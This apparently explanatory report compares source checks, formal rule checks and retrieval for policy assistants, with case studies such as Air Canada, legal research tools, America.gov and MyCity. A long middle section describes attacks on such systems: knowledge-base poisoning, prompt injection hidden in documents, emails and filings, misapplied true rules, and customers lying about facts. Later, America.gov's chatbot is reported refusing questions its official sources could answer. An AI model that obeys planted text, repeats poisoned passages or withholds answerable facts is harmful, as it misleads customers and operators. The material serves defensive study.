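The team at T-Tech first trained a model with a reward for making supported claims, covering what human staff had told customers, and consulting the right documents. A judge model, GPT-5.5, then flagged 26.7% of its answers for ungrounded claims or broken rules. Adding a separate penalty for breaking rules cut this to 17.2%, and the model also answered more questions. Rewarding supported claims had not been enough to teach the model which supported facts it had to withhold or include.

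The team's comparison of the judge's verdicts with those of human assessors on 1,025 answers suggests how common the problem can be. In 124 of the answers that both had flagged, the judge found only broken rules and no grounding problem. The team or the assessors confirmed the broken rule in 101 of these, about a tenth of all the answers. Some of these answers left out required information rather than revealing too much.

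The finished assistant had much less of this problem. The table shows the share of answers with each fault, both for the assistant and for a model trained to imitate good answers.

| Fault | Model trained by imitation | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Used information from outside its sources | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Distorted the evidence | 10.2% | 8.0% |
| Contradicted the evidence | 0.2% | 0.2% |
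| Broke a response rule | 12.2% | 6.3% |
| Any of these | 13.6% | 8.6% |

Of the finished assistant's answers, 8.0% distorted the evidence and 6.3% broke a rule. These rates add up to 14.3%, but only 8.6% of answers had any fault, so at least 5.7% had both. At most 0.6% of answers, therefore, broke a rule without also distorting the evidence.

These percentages depend on the judge. The finished assistant's overall rate was 8.6% with GPT-5.5 as the judge and 1.5% with Kimi K3, but the assistant did better than the imitation model under all four judges tested.

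A formal rule check wouldn't automatically solve the disclosure problem, because the airline's rules describe what a passenger is owed, not what the assistant may tell a particular person. Suppose the staff notes permit a €50 voucher for passengers who complain but forbid mentioning it to anyone else. The policy model would need one variable for whether the passenger has complained and another for whether the answer mentions the voucher. T-Tech instead gave the rules to a model judge as ordinary text, so its compliance test doesn't use a solver.

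### Whether similarity search suits rules

Bogliolo (2026), in *Euclid-MCP*, argues that searching for similar text is fundamentally the wrong method for applying rules. A decision has to follow from the rules, and finding a passage similar to the question doesn't show that the decision does. The retrieved rules must also be complete and consistent, but a search for the nearest matches can easily miss an exception. Finally, an auditor needs to see how the decision was derived, which a list of similar passages doesn't show.

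Bogliolo's system, Euclid-MCP, has a language model write facts and rules in a simple notation. Software translates them into Prolog, and a Prolog engine derives the answer and returns a proof. The experiments compare Euclid-MCP with two models working alone, on five small problems and five questions about a large set of access permissions.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B alone | Qwen3-Coder 480B alone | Llama 3.1 8B with Euclid-MCP |
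|---|---|---|---|
| Small problems, 5 to 15 facts each | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Permissions of 1,000 users, 1,053 facts | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

When asked how many users could deploy software, the models alone answered 100 and 901. The correct number was 103. The models probably never received the whole list of 1,053 facts. Their inputs on the large task averaged only 386 and 435 tokens, while the small problems took about 130 tokens for at most 15 facts, so the whole list should have taken thousands. Bogliolo attributes such errors to the size of the problem, but if the list was incomplete, the wrong counts are little evidence of how well the models reason.

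None of the experiments includes a retrieval system either. Bogliolo's comparison with retrieval only lists properties, so the argument relies on reasoning about how search works rather than on measurements.

The best reply is that retrieval systems use similarity to choose text, not to apply its rules, which a language model does afterward. The objection is therefore strongest when the chosen text is incomplete, and one way to prevent that is to link each exception to its general rule. A policy as short as the airline's doesn't need a search. Bogliolo accepts part of this, describing Euclid-MCP as a complement to retrieval and conceding that the engine is rarely worth the overhead when the facts fit in a model's input and the reasoning is short.

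Stoianov and colleagues provide some evidence that poor search isn't always the main cause of faulty answers. On 207 conversations that depended on the knowledge base, they replaced the finished assistant's search results with the correct material, and the share of faulty answers barely changed, from 8.3% to 8.2%. Giving GPT-5.5 the entire knowledge base, about 47,000 tokens, reduced its rate only from 17.5% to 17.1%. Their assistant searched by keyword rather than by similarity, but the results suggest that better search of any kind would have made little difference there.

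That result also counts against relying on a model alone, since GPT-5.5 made mistakes in about one answer in six even when given every document. The disagreement is over how reliably models apply the rules they are given. In IBM's baggage-fee test, logic did far better than a prompt containing the whole policy. Although the prompted model's replies were very short, this test is better evidence for Bogliolo's side than the Euclid-MCP experiments are. T-Tech's experience supports the opposite view for simpler questions. Its system used no solver in live use, and experts found critical errors in 0.7% of the 722 parts of conversations they reviewed.

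Bogliolo recommends combining the methods by retrieving the relevant policies and then having the engine apply them. But if the search decides which rules reach the engine, this brings back the problem the engine was supposed to solve. Given clause A but not clause B, a Prolog program would conclude, with a proof, that the passenger at the gate gets no refund.

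## Attacks through documents, questions and claimed facts

An attacker can deliberately cause the kind of wrong answer that the passenger turned away at the gate gets by accident when a search misses clause B. Someone who can add or edit a document can plant a false rule in it or hide instructions to the model there. This person needn't be an employee, because many indexes also take in web pages, emails or files from suppliers. Someone who can only write questions can put instructions in a question or lie about the facts of the case.

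### Planted documents

Suppose an attacker gets a page into the airline's index with a one-year deadline for denied-boarding claims. The model may then tell a passenger on day 75 that she can still claim. A fraudster might instead plant a false phone number for refund claims.

A single planted page can reach many customers. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026), one planted rule made up 1.6% of a collection of rules, and the system retrieved it for about 85% of the test prompts. Approved document sets are often small too, so a planted page competes with few genuine ones.

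Models often repeat what a planted passage states. *Right Facts, Wrong Rule* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, against an attack that uses one false document per question. The models gave the attacker's answer 67.3% of the time. Five published defences cut this to between 12.1% and 31.4%.

Some of these defences have the model answer from separate passages or groups of passages and then combine the answers, which limits the influence of any one passage. This suits quiz questions better than policies. Read alone, clause A gives the passenger at the gate no refund, clause B gives her one, and clause D doesn't settle her case, so the model needs to read the three together.

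Other defences filter out suspicious passages or warn the model about them. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared both approaches on Llama 3 8B, an older open model, with one planted passage per question. A judge model counted the answers that endorsed the planted claim.

| Defence | HotpotQA (of 100) | Natural Questions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 42 |
| Instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence | 61 | 55 |
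| TrustRAG, which filters passages and resolves conflicts | 11 | 7 |

The instruction made things worse, and it isn't clear why. TrustRAG worked much better, but it may have made ordinary answers less useful. On 200 HotpotQA questions with no planted passages, the judge could not classify 147 of its answers as right or wrong, compared with 80 without a defence.

Dahal and Xiong also tried detectors that make the system abstain when the passages' search scores look unusual. On HotpotQA, with one planted passage per question, two of these detectors stopped 59 of the 60 answers containing the attacker's claim. With five planted passages per question, they stopped none of the 96 such answers. A planted passage stands out among genuine ones, but not when most of the results are planted.

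Published results for filters may be too favourable. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) rebuilt one filter and found that it missed 19.1% of planted passages. The way the test set was made had given the planted passages a shared telltale feature, and without it the filter missed 76.3%. They also found that 12 of 21 published evaluations don't report how often the defence wrongly rejects genuine passages at the setting it uses. An airline needs that figure because a filter that removes clause B does the same damage as a search that misses it.

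A false document can mislead a model even when true ones are available. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) put one false article at the top of the first search results in a simulated web. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though it could run unlimited searches and find true articles. It hardly searched more than it did without the false article. People's accuracy with the same search tool fell only from 98% to 93%, though that sample was small. An assistant with an approved document set has even less reason to doubt a passage, since it is instructed to treat every passage as authoritative.

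A newer model resisted better on some subjects. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), outdated documents overrode GPT-5.5's correct answers in 74 of 83 cases about medicine but in only 2 of 15 about policy. The policy result is weak reassurance for an airline because the sample is tiny and the model could already answer nearly all the questions correctly. It may never have learned the airline's own deadline, and would then have no correct answer to contradict a planted one.

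### Why a source check approves planted text

An attacker writes a planted passage to support a particular false answer, so a check that compares the answer with its source will pass it, just as it passes an answer based on an outdated document. The more closely the model follows the planted passage, the higher its answer should score.

Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, measured this with a system that both compares answers with their sources and screens the sources themselves. In a test with about 15 altered documents among 100 samples, comparing answers with sources caught none of the altered cases. The full system caught 40%, with no false alarms. Its success depended heavily on the kind of alteration:

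| Alteration to the document | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Added an instruction to the model | 100% |
| Added a contradictory statement | 53.3% |
| Added false qualifications or hedges | 20% |
| Swapped names or numbers | 0% |

Each row is based on only about 15 altered documents, and the search may not have returned all of them. But the last row makes sense, because a passage with a swapped number looks like any other. Changing clause D from 60 days to 30 would be an example. Ordinary software can catch such a change by comparing each passage with a copy of the approved text, as long as the attacker can't edit the copy too.

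A rule check gives some protection here. AWS has customers save a fixed version of their tested policy model before using it, so a page planted in the index afterwards doesn't change the rules. If the assistant tells the passenger on day 75 that she is entitled to a refund, the verdict is still Invalid. But the false phone number would get through, because the policy model has no variable for phone numbers. If the airline later rebuilds its rules from an altered document, the false deadline becomes a rule unless a reviewer notices it.

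### Instructions hidden in documents

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's instructions reach the model in a document. The model receives its legitimate instructions and its documents as one stretch of text, and it has no completely reliable way to tell them apart.

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a harmless case in which two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, had to write worked answers to a five-question algebra quiz. The PDF's text also contained a sixth problem that was invisible on the page, and both assistants solved it. An employee who approves a document by reading it on screen could miss such hidden text, so the airline should review the text its software extracts.

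People already try this outside experiments. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate AI assistants as well as their users. Schneier (2026), in *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, notes a court filing with hidden instructions for AI to side with the filer. An airline's source check could face the same problem because the checking model also reads the retrieved passages, and one of them could contain an instruction to approve the answer.

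Attack success rates vary widely by model and setting. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition with 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. All the models were vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average was higher on the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), where 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised, according to a judge model. Anthropic reports that its later Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company behind the competition.

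A low success rate per attempt gives little protection if the attacker can keep trying. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have replaced. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, about 25 attempts would have made success nearly certain. Some of the attacks or tasks must therefore have been much harder than others.

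These tests mostly involve agents that can act, for example by running code. An assistant that can only answer questions about refunds can do less harm, though it can still give a customer a false promise or a fraudster's phone number. Narrow permissions are therefore a useful defence, even if they don't make the answers correct.

The simplest defence is to add a warning to the prompt, such as an order to ignore instructions in documents, but the model may still follow the attacker's text. *MINE* (2026) instead filters the passages before the model reads them, keeping the parts most relevant to the question. This can remove an instruction unrelated to refunds. It seems less likely to remove a false refund rule, which is highly relevant, and it could remove clause D, which has little in common with most questions about refunds.

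### The exemption for source text

AWS's guardrails, which include both its source check and its rule check, can also detect prompt attacks. But by default, they don't scan text marked only as a grounding source for these attacks. According to AWS's documentation, the contextual grounding check uses that text as its reference, and the text is exempt from every other guardrail policy, including the filters for harmful content and sensitive information.

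An airline could therefore turn on prompt-attack detection and wrongly assume that it covers the retrieved passages. A passage with a hidden instruction would reach the model unscreened, and the grounding check would then check the answer against that same passage.

Developers can fix this with a documented setting, which gives the passages two labels, `grounding_source` and `guard_content`, instead of only the first. In the programming interface that uses tags, the developer puts the grounding-source tag inside a guard-content tag. The passages then still serve as the reference, and the other policies evaluate them as well.

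| Label on the text | Role in the grounding check | Checked by other policies? |
|---|---|---|
| `grounding_source` | Reference | No |
| `grounding_source` and `guard_content` | Reference | Yes |
| `query` | User's question | No |
| `query` and `guard_content` | User's question | Yes |

The exemption for questions matters at least as much, because any user can write a question. The airline should test the change before relying on it, since its baggage rules may mention knives and firearms, which a content filter could flag. Prompt-attack detection also looks for instructions, so it can't be expected to catch a false deadline.

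AWS combines all the text marked as a grounding source and evaluates it together. If a customer uploads a letter that promises a refund and the software marks it as a source, the letter counts as much as the approved policy, so customers' files need to stay out of the grounding sources.

### True rules applied to the wrong case

An attack can work without any false statements. Suppose the airline's index contains a rule that group bookings must be claimed within 14 days. The passenger at the gate is travelling alone and writes on day 20, but the model applies the group rule and tells her she is too late. The rule is true and states whom it covers, so checking the document for errors wouldn't prevent the mistake.

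Fan and colleagues studied this kind of failure. One of their examples concerns Android. The Apache 2.0 licence covers most Android software, while GPLv2 covers patches to its Linux kernel. After receiving documents about the kernel, a model answered that GPLv2 covers most Android software, even though the documents applied GPLv2 only to kernel patches and the correct evidence was still available.

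The researchers made 4,000 attempts with questions that all three of their models had answered correctly without the added documents. An automated system tried to find a real rule outside the question's scope and write two or three accurate documents around it. On average, the models gave the intended wrong answer in 47.1% of attempts, counting the 1,243 attempts that produced no documents as failures.

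The documents were meant to be entirely true and to state each rule's limits, but human auditors found that about 76% of the document sets they examined met these conditions. A separate audit counted wrong answers only when the documents were valid, and found them in 36.1% of attempts.

Deleting the documents would be a poor solution because other customers need them. In 240 paired tests, the same documents led to the intended wrong answer 70.8% of the time on the original question, but to the right answer 84.7% of the time on a question the rule did cover. Neutral text of the same length led to the wrong answer 1.9% of the time.

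The models often failed to use what they could recognise when asked directly. For 76.2% of the responses that gave the intended wrong answer, the same model correctly told the researchers that the rule didn't apply.

Fan and colleagues' remedy uses two calls to the model. The first identifies what the question requires, lists the rules in the passages with their limits, and judges which ones apply. The second answers using only those rules. They compared it with other checks that also used two calls:

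| Check | Intended wrong answers | Right answers to legitimate questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 85.1% |
| Screening passages | 67.6% | 82.9% |
| Checking facts | 65.1% | 81.6% |
| Checking that the answer fits the task | 31.2% | 79.5% |
| Checking that each rule applies | 16.4% | 82.1% |

Checking applicability cut the errors by more than three quarters, but it lowered accuracy on legitimate questions by three percentage points and raised average token use from 2,900 to 5,000. The second call has to follow the first call's judgements. When the model judged applicability but its answer didn't have to follow that judgement, it still gave the wrong answer the attacker intended 52.7% of the time.

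In a separate test, attackers who adapted to the check raised the error rate from 12.1% to 24.1%. Against plain false documents, the check left 28.9% of answers wrong, compared with 12.1% for the best of the other defences. An organisation that faces both kinds of attack needs to check where its documents come from as well as whether their rules apply. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) found a related weakness in search agents, which took true evidence about a similar question and used it to answer the original one. Prompting the agents to check the question's exact constraints reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them.

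Formal rules should help because they include the conditions under which they apply. A policy model can make "group booking" a condition of the 14-day limit, so the solver can't use that limit to prove the passenger is too late unless the facts of her case include a group booking. Fan and colleagues didn't test a solver, but one of their results is consistent with this. When people supplied the correct task, rules, limits and judgements, the error rate fell from 16.4% to 5.4%. A reviewed policy model supplies the rules and limits in advance, though language models still have to translate the passenger's case into logic.

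### Customers who lie

A passenger who overslept could write, "You denied me boarding ten days ago. Can I have my money back?" Clause B supports a "yes", so that answer passes the source check. The rule check takes her statement as a premise and returns Valid. The airline has then approved a refund it doesn't owe, even though both checks worked correctly.

The fake doctor's note in AWS's documentation passes the check for a similar reason, since the policy may have no variable for whether a note is genuine. Adding one wouldn't be enough, because the translation will set it to true if the student writes that the note is real.

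The facts have to come from a source the customer can't edit. The airline's booking system should record who was denied boarding, when the flight left and how late it was. Software can give those values to the solver and ignore the customer's version. For the passenger who overslept, clause A then applies and the "yes" becomes Invalid.

Some facts, such as a death in the family, won't be in the airline's records. The assistant can then answer conditionally: "If we denied you boarding, you are entitled to a refund." That answer is right whether or not the passenger is honest, and an employee can ask for evidence before paying. A lie does much more damage when software issues the refund as soon as the check returns Valid.

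A customer can also put instructions in the question to distort its translation. AWS states that its rule check doesn't protect against prompt injection and validates manipulated input as it arrives. Requiring three models to agree on a translation may not help much, because all three receive the same instruction. AWS advises using its content filters alongside the rule check, so it is especially important that the question isn't labelled only `query`.

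## Failures of assistants in public use

The best-known failures of public assistants happened without an attacker, when customers, reporters and researchers asked ordinary questions and got bad answers. Outsiders can usually see only the question and the answer, so they often can't tell which step went wrong.

### Air Canada's bereavement fares

The chatbot case mentioned at the start began on 11 November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died. Rivers (2024) sets out the facts in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that someone who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to another page on the site, which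 ruled out requests made after travel was complete.

Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, applied for the reduction on 17 November, and exchanged emails with Air Canada for months without getting it. An employee admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link.

Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, for which Moffatt had to prove five things:

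- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
- That reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

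The link didn't help Air Canada either, because Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site more than another, or check one against the other. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy of them. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental development of law previously applied to pre-programmed tools. If that is right, a company's liability probably doesn't depend on whether a language model or a script produced the answer.

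It isn't known whether a language model or a script written by staff produced this answer, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. The exchange took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a script is quite plausible. In that case, the airline had published two conflicting texts about the same fare, and the fault was in the source.

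A source check would have caught the error only if it compared the answer with the bereavement page. If it had compared the answer with a faulty script, the answer would have passed as fully supported. An airline with scripted replies could still check each script once against the official policy before any customer reads it.

A rule check could also have caught the error if the policy model had a rule denying the reduction to anyone who applies after travelling. But the chatbot wrote about submitting a ticket for the reduced rate, which might be translated as a right to apply rather than a right to the money. A policy model without a variable for applications couldn't test that claim.

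Moffatt applied the day before the return flight, when one of the two tickets was still unused. Half the claim could therefore depend on whether "travel has been completed" refers to each ticket or to the whole trip. Rivers didn't have to settle this, because the claim rested on what the chatbot had told Moffatt, but anyone writing a formal rule would have to.

### Legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell research tools that search large collections of cases, statutes and commentary, then write an answer with citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, 2025) reports a Stanford-led test in spring 2024 of three of these tools.

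The researchers wrote 202 questions and registered their study plan in advance. Some were general research questions, some depended on the date or jurisdiction, some asked for simple facts about a case, and some contained a false premise. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or cited a source that didn't support the claim. They counted refusals, and correct answers without supporting citations, as incomplete.

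This definition of hallucination includes both false statements and true statements that cite the wrong case. That makes sense for lawyers, who have to cite the case in court. The last column below excludes incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
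| Ask Practical Law AI | under 23% | over 60% | 17% | over 42% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on 17% of the questions. But Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers, and a lawyer who got one was about twice as likely to be misled as a lawyer who got one from Lexis+ AI. Like soundness, the hallucination rate improves when a system abstains more. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43% of the questions, so retrieval did help.

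Magesh and colleagues identified four causes of failure, and a single answer could have more than one. The search could return the wrong material. It could also return material that didn't apply, such as an overruled case or one from another jurisdiction. The model could accept a false premise in the question, or it could reason badly from the right material.

One answer from Lexis+ AI presented the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current. The test comes from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a 1992 Supreme Court case that the court overruled in 2022. A source check would probably pass the answer, because *Casey* does set out the test. A check on whether the case is still good law would catch the error, and legal publishers already keep records of overruled cases.

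Source checks are better suited to catching citations that don't support the claim, provided the checking model reads the cited passage. Rule checks would be of little use here because lawyers can ask these tools about any area of law, and nobody has a formal model of all of it. Much of the law also depends on vague terms such as "undue burden".

Both vendors disputed the results. LexisNexis replied that its promise of no hallucinations covered its linked citations, not every statement in an answer. That promise means only that the links lead to real documents, a much weaker guarantee than many buyers would assume. Thomson Reuters reported accuracy of about 90% for Westlaw's tool in its own tests, based on how customers use the product. It also objected that the first version of the study had tested Ask Practical Law AI on questions outside its purpose. The researchers had asked for access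 to Westlaw's tool but received it only after that version appeared. They then added the tool to the study.

The questions were deliberately hard, so the hallucination rates probably overstate how often these tools misled lawyers in everyday work in 2024. The rates are also out of date, because the vendors have since changed their products and the models behind them. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI reported overall scores of 74% to 78% for three other legal research tools and ChatGPT on about 200 questions, compared with 69% for lawyers. Those scores combine accuracy with the quality of the sources and the presentation, so they can't be compared with the hallucination rates. But they suggest that specialised tools had little advantage over a general assistant by then.

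### America.gov and health questions

The US government launched the chatbot America.gov on 29 September 2026. It answers questions about benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility from more than 29,000 official sources, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026). It uses language models from Google (Gemini) and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (Grok).

The America.gov chatbot has a very large set of approved documents. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) quotes the site's slogan that it turns "29,000 websites into one". Reviewing each website for just ten minutes would take more than 4,800 hours, and a website can have thousands of pages. The government has most likely approved publishers rather than individual texts, so the chatbot can be no more reliable than the pages those agencies have online.

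The weakness is easiest to see with health. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder, a doctor and medical correspondent for CBS News, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects. It got some right and some wrong. America.gov promises answers "only from official government sources", which for health include the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency.

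Such a system can give a wrong health answer because the model misstates a correct page, which a source check could catch, or because it faithfully repeats a page that is wrong. In November 2025, for example, the CDC changed its website to suggest that vaccines may cause autism, as Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) reported. Large studies have found no such link.

A source check would approve an answer that followed that page, as it would for any false source. The CDC made the change ten months before America.gov's launch, and there is no public evidence that the chatbot has used the page. A rule check doesn't help with this kind of question, because whether vaccines cause autism is a question of fact, not policy.

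Official sources can also correct official claims. In August, President Trump said the country was "requiring" 72 shots for children. When Legum (2026) asked the America.gov chatbot about this in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, it answered that the United States doesn't require 72 shots and that the CDC issues guidance for clinicians.

Scoring only the final answer mixes the model's mistakes with errors in the agency's pages. To separate them, a tester has to save the cited page along with each answer. One reviewer can then judge whether the page supports the answer, and a medical expert can judge whether the page itself is right.

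### America.gov's changing political answers

America.gov also stopped answering some questions its sources could settle. The first refusals came while Trump was still speaking at the launch event, according to Kinnard, Rugaber and Weissert (2026), in *Trump touts America.gov, but its AI answers undercut many of his statements*. Over the next day the answers changed repeatedly, and Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found that they also differed between users.

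| When | Response | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September, at first | Fraud did not change the result of the 2020 election | Kinnard and colleagues |
| 29 September, during the launch event | Refused questions about the election, Trump's impeachments and his felony convictions | Kinnard and colleagues |
| 29 September, morning | Official figures show no sharp fall in grocery prices since January 2025 | Legum |
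| 29 September, afternoon | Refused the question about grocery prices | Legum |
| 29 September, evening | Answered questions of this kind again | Legum |
| 30 September, morning | Refused to tell Lotz who won in 2020, but told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden did | Lotz |
| 30 September, by late afternoon | Told Lotz that Biden won | Lotz |

The other reports show that, even on the second day, the chatbot contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) oversimplifies the change by describing it as a shift from answering on the first day to refusing on the second.

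The cause isn't known. The White House said only that the site would continue to be updated, and the government hasn't published the chatbot's instructions. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. A question might be on the borderline of what the model treats as political, so chance decides the response. Gemini and Grok might also handle such questions differently. The site may also store an answer for up to two hours and reuse it. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads an organisation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could be the reason but added that the guardrails might be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants.

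Storing responses could make a chance refusal look deliberate. If a model refuses a borderline question once and the site stores that refusal, everyone served from the same store could get it for two hours, while users elsewhere get an answer. However, the refusals during the launch event covered at least three subjects at about the same time, which a change in the instructions would explain more simply. A handful of screenshots cannot confirm either explanation.

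A source check wouldn't catch these refusals, because a refusal contains no factual claim to check against a passage. A relevance score might flag them. The better test is whether the retrieved passages were sufficient to answer the question, because if they were, the refusal was unnecessary. The operator could also have identified the cause within a day by asking the same few hundred questions every hour and recording which model answered, under which instructions, and whether the answer came from storage.

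A benefits assistant may reasonably decline political questions, but grocery prices are an official statistic. If the assistant refuses to give them, the user can't tell whether the government has no figures or is withholding them.

The next version of America.gov, due in early 2027, is meant to let people complete applications and renewals. Errors about eligibility will matter more then, and formal rules could catch them. The site also accepts PDF uploads, so its operators will need to keep users' files separate from the official sources.

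### New York City's MyCity chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot for business owners on its MyCity website. It ran on Microsoft's AI services and was meant to draw on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages for businesses. In March 2024, The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, reported that the chatbot was advising people to break the law. It wrongly told landlords that they could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, employers that they could take a share of workers' tips, and shops that they could refuse cash.

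The city never published the passages retrieved for these answers, so it isn't known which step failed. The voucher answer has at least two plausible explanations. The model could easily have relied on its training and given the national answer, since federal law doesn't generally require private landlords to accept vouchers. Or the search could have found a page about vouchers that didn't mention the city's ban on refusing them.

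In the first case, a source check should have flagged the answer as unsupported. In the second, it might have passed the answer if the page described the voucher scheme as voluntary. A rule check would have caught the error in both cases if its rules included the ban. The rule "A landlord may not refuse a tenant for paying with a voucher" is short and fairly precise, and the answer "no, you don't have to accept them" contradicts it. But a policy model built only from pages written for businesses could easily lack a housing rule, so the check would not have tested the answer.

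The city kept the chatbot online after the report and added stronger warnings. These were a weak remedy, because a business owner who has to check every answer against the law gains little from asking. Mayor Eric Adams defended the chatbot as a pilot whose mistakes the city would fix. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and announced that the city would shut it down to save money.

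### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers questions from the pages of GOV.UK, the British government's main website. The Government Digital Service tested it on a small group of invited users before offering it widely, and published the results of a first pilot in January 2024. Nearly 70% of those who responded found the answers useful, and just under 65% were satisfied.

The service nevertheless concluded that the answers weren't accurate enough for a government website. It had found a few hallucinations, mostly in response to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Users' ratings are a poor substitute for checking accuracy, because people ask about rules they don't already know, so an invented deadline can seem as useful as a real one. In November 2024 the service moved to a larger trial for up to 15,000 business users.

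Ambiguous questions are difficult for a source check. If someone asks "Do I need to register?", the assistant may explain registration for value added tax when the person meant registering as an employer. The grounding score is still high because the passages support every sentence. A rule check that translates the question several times is more likely to reveal the ambiguity, because the translations may disagree about which registration the person meant. Asking the user would take less work than either check.

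### How often each step failed

These cases are too few and too poorly documented to estimate how often each step fails. They also aren't a random sample, because reporters look for striking mistakes and are unlikely to cover a refund answer that left out a deadline.

Only the legal study used a fixed set of questions and traced its errors to causes. It found failures in the search, the choice of authority and the reasoning, often several in the same answer, so its errors can't be divided into separate shares by cause. The record on Air Canada shows that two of the airline's own texts conflicted, but not how the chatbot arrived at its answer. The public evidence on MyCity and America.gov doesn't show which step failed.

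The operators could produce the missing figures from their own logs. For each wrong answer in a random sample, a reviewer would look for the first step that failed:

1. If the approved documents are wrong, contradictory or silent on the point, the failure is in the source.
2. If the documents are right but the search didn't return every passage needed, it is in the search.
3. If the passages were complete but the answer contains a claim they don't support, it is in the generation.
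4. If every claim has support but the conclusion is wrong for this person's case, it is in the application of a rule.

Assigning each error to the first failed step makes the shares add up to 100%, but it hides later faults. If the search misses clause B, for example, reviewers can't tell whether the model would have misapplied it. They should therefore supply the missing passages and run the question again before concluding that better search would have fixed the answer.

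## Using retrieval, source checks and rule checks together

An organisation doesn't have to choose between the two pipelines. AWS lets customers use its grounding check and up to two rule policies on the same answer. For the airline, a combined system would work in this order:

1. Software retrieves passages, filtered by date and access rights.
2. A language model writes an answer from them, or abstains.
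3. A source check tests every claim against the passages.
4. If the question falls under the formal rules, a rule check tests the conclusion.
5. The airline's own software decides what to do with the answer.

Step 4 needs a way to tell which questions the rules cover. The airline could send every answer to the rule check and see which ones the check can't translate, but then customers asking about seat sizes would wait as long as those asking about refunds. Sorting questions by topic first is quicker, but a refund question sorted into the wrong group gets no rule check.

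For step 5, AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* suggests serving the answer, rewriting it or asking for clarification, among other options. Buliani and colleagues also mention falling back to a safe default, which for the airline could mean passing the case to an employee. The choice should depend on both results:

| Source check | Rule check | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
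| Pass | Valid | Serve the answer |
| Pass | Satisfiable | Look up the missing fact, ask for it, or state the condition |
| Pass | Invalid | Add the clauses behind the contradicting rules, then rewrite |
| Fail | Valid | Search again for the supporting clause |
| Fail | No translation | Delete the unsupported claim |
| Either | Impossible | Ask which fact is right, or pass the case to an employee |

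The third and fourth rows use the links that AWS keeps between rules and the statements they came from. If the search missed clause B, the solver's verdict includes the rule made from it, and software can follow the link from that rule back to the text of the clause.

### One incomplete answer

Suppose the passenger turned away at the gate gives no date, and the model answers, "Yes, you are entitled to a refund." This answer passes the source check, but the rule check returns only Satisfiable, because she would get a refund on day 10 but not on day 75.

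The solver returns both cases, so the software can detect that the departure date is missing. If she has logged in, it can take the date from her booking. Otherwise it can prompt her for it, or have the model write, "You are entitled to a refund if you claim within 60 days of departure."

Both checks should then run again, because a rewrite can introduce new errors. If the model also adds that the money will arrive within a week, the rule check will miss this because it has no variable for payment times, but the source check should flag it.

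### Rewriting with the solver's feedback

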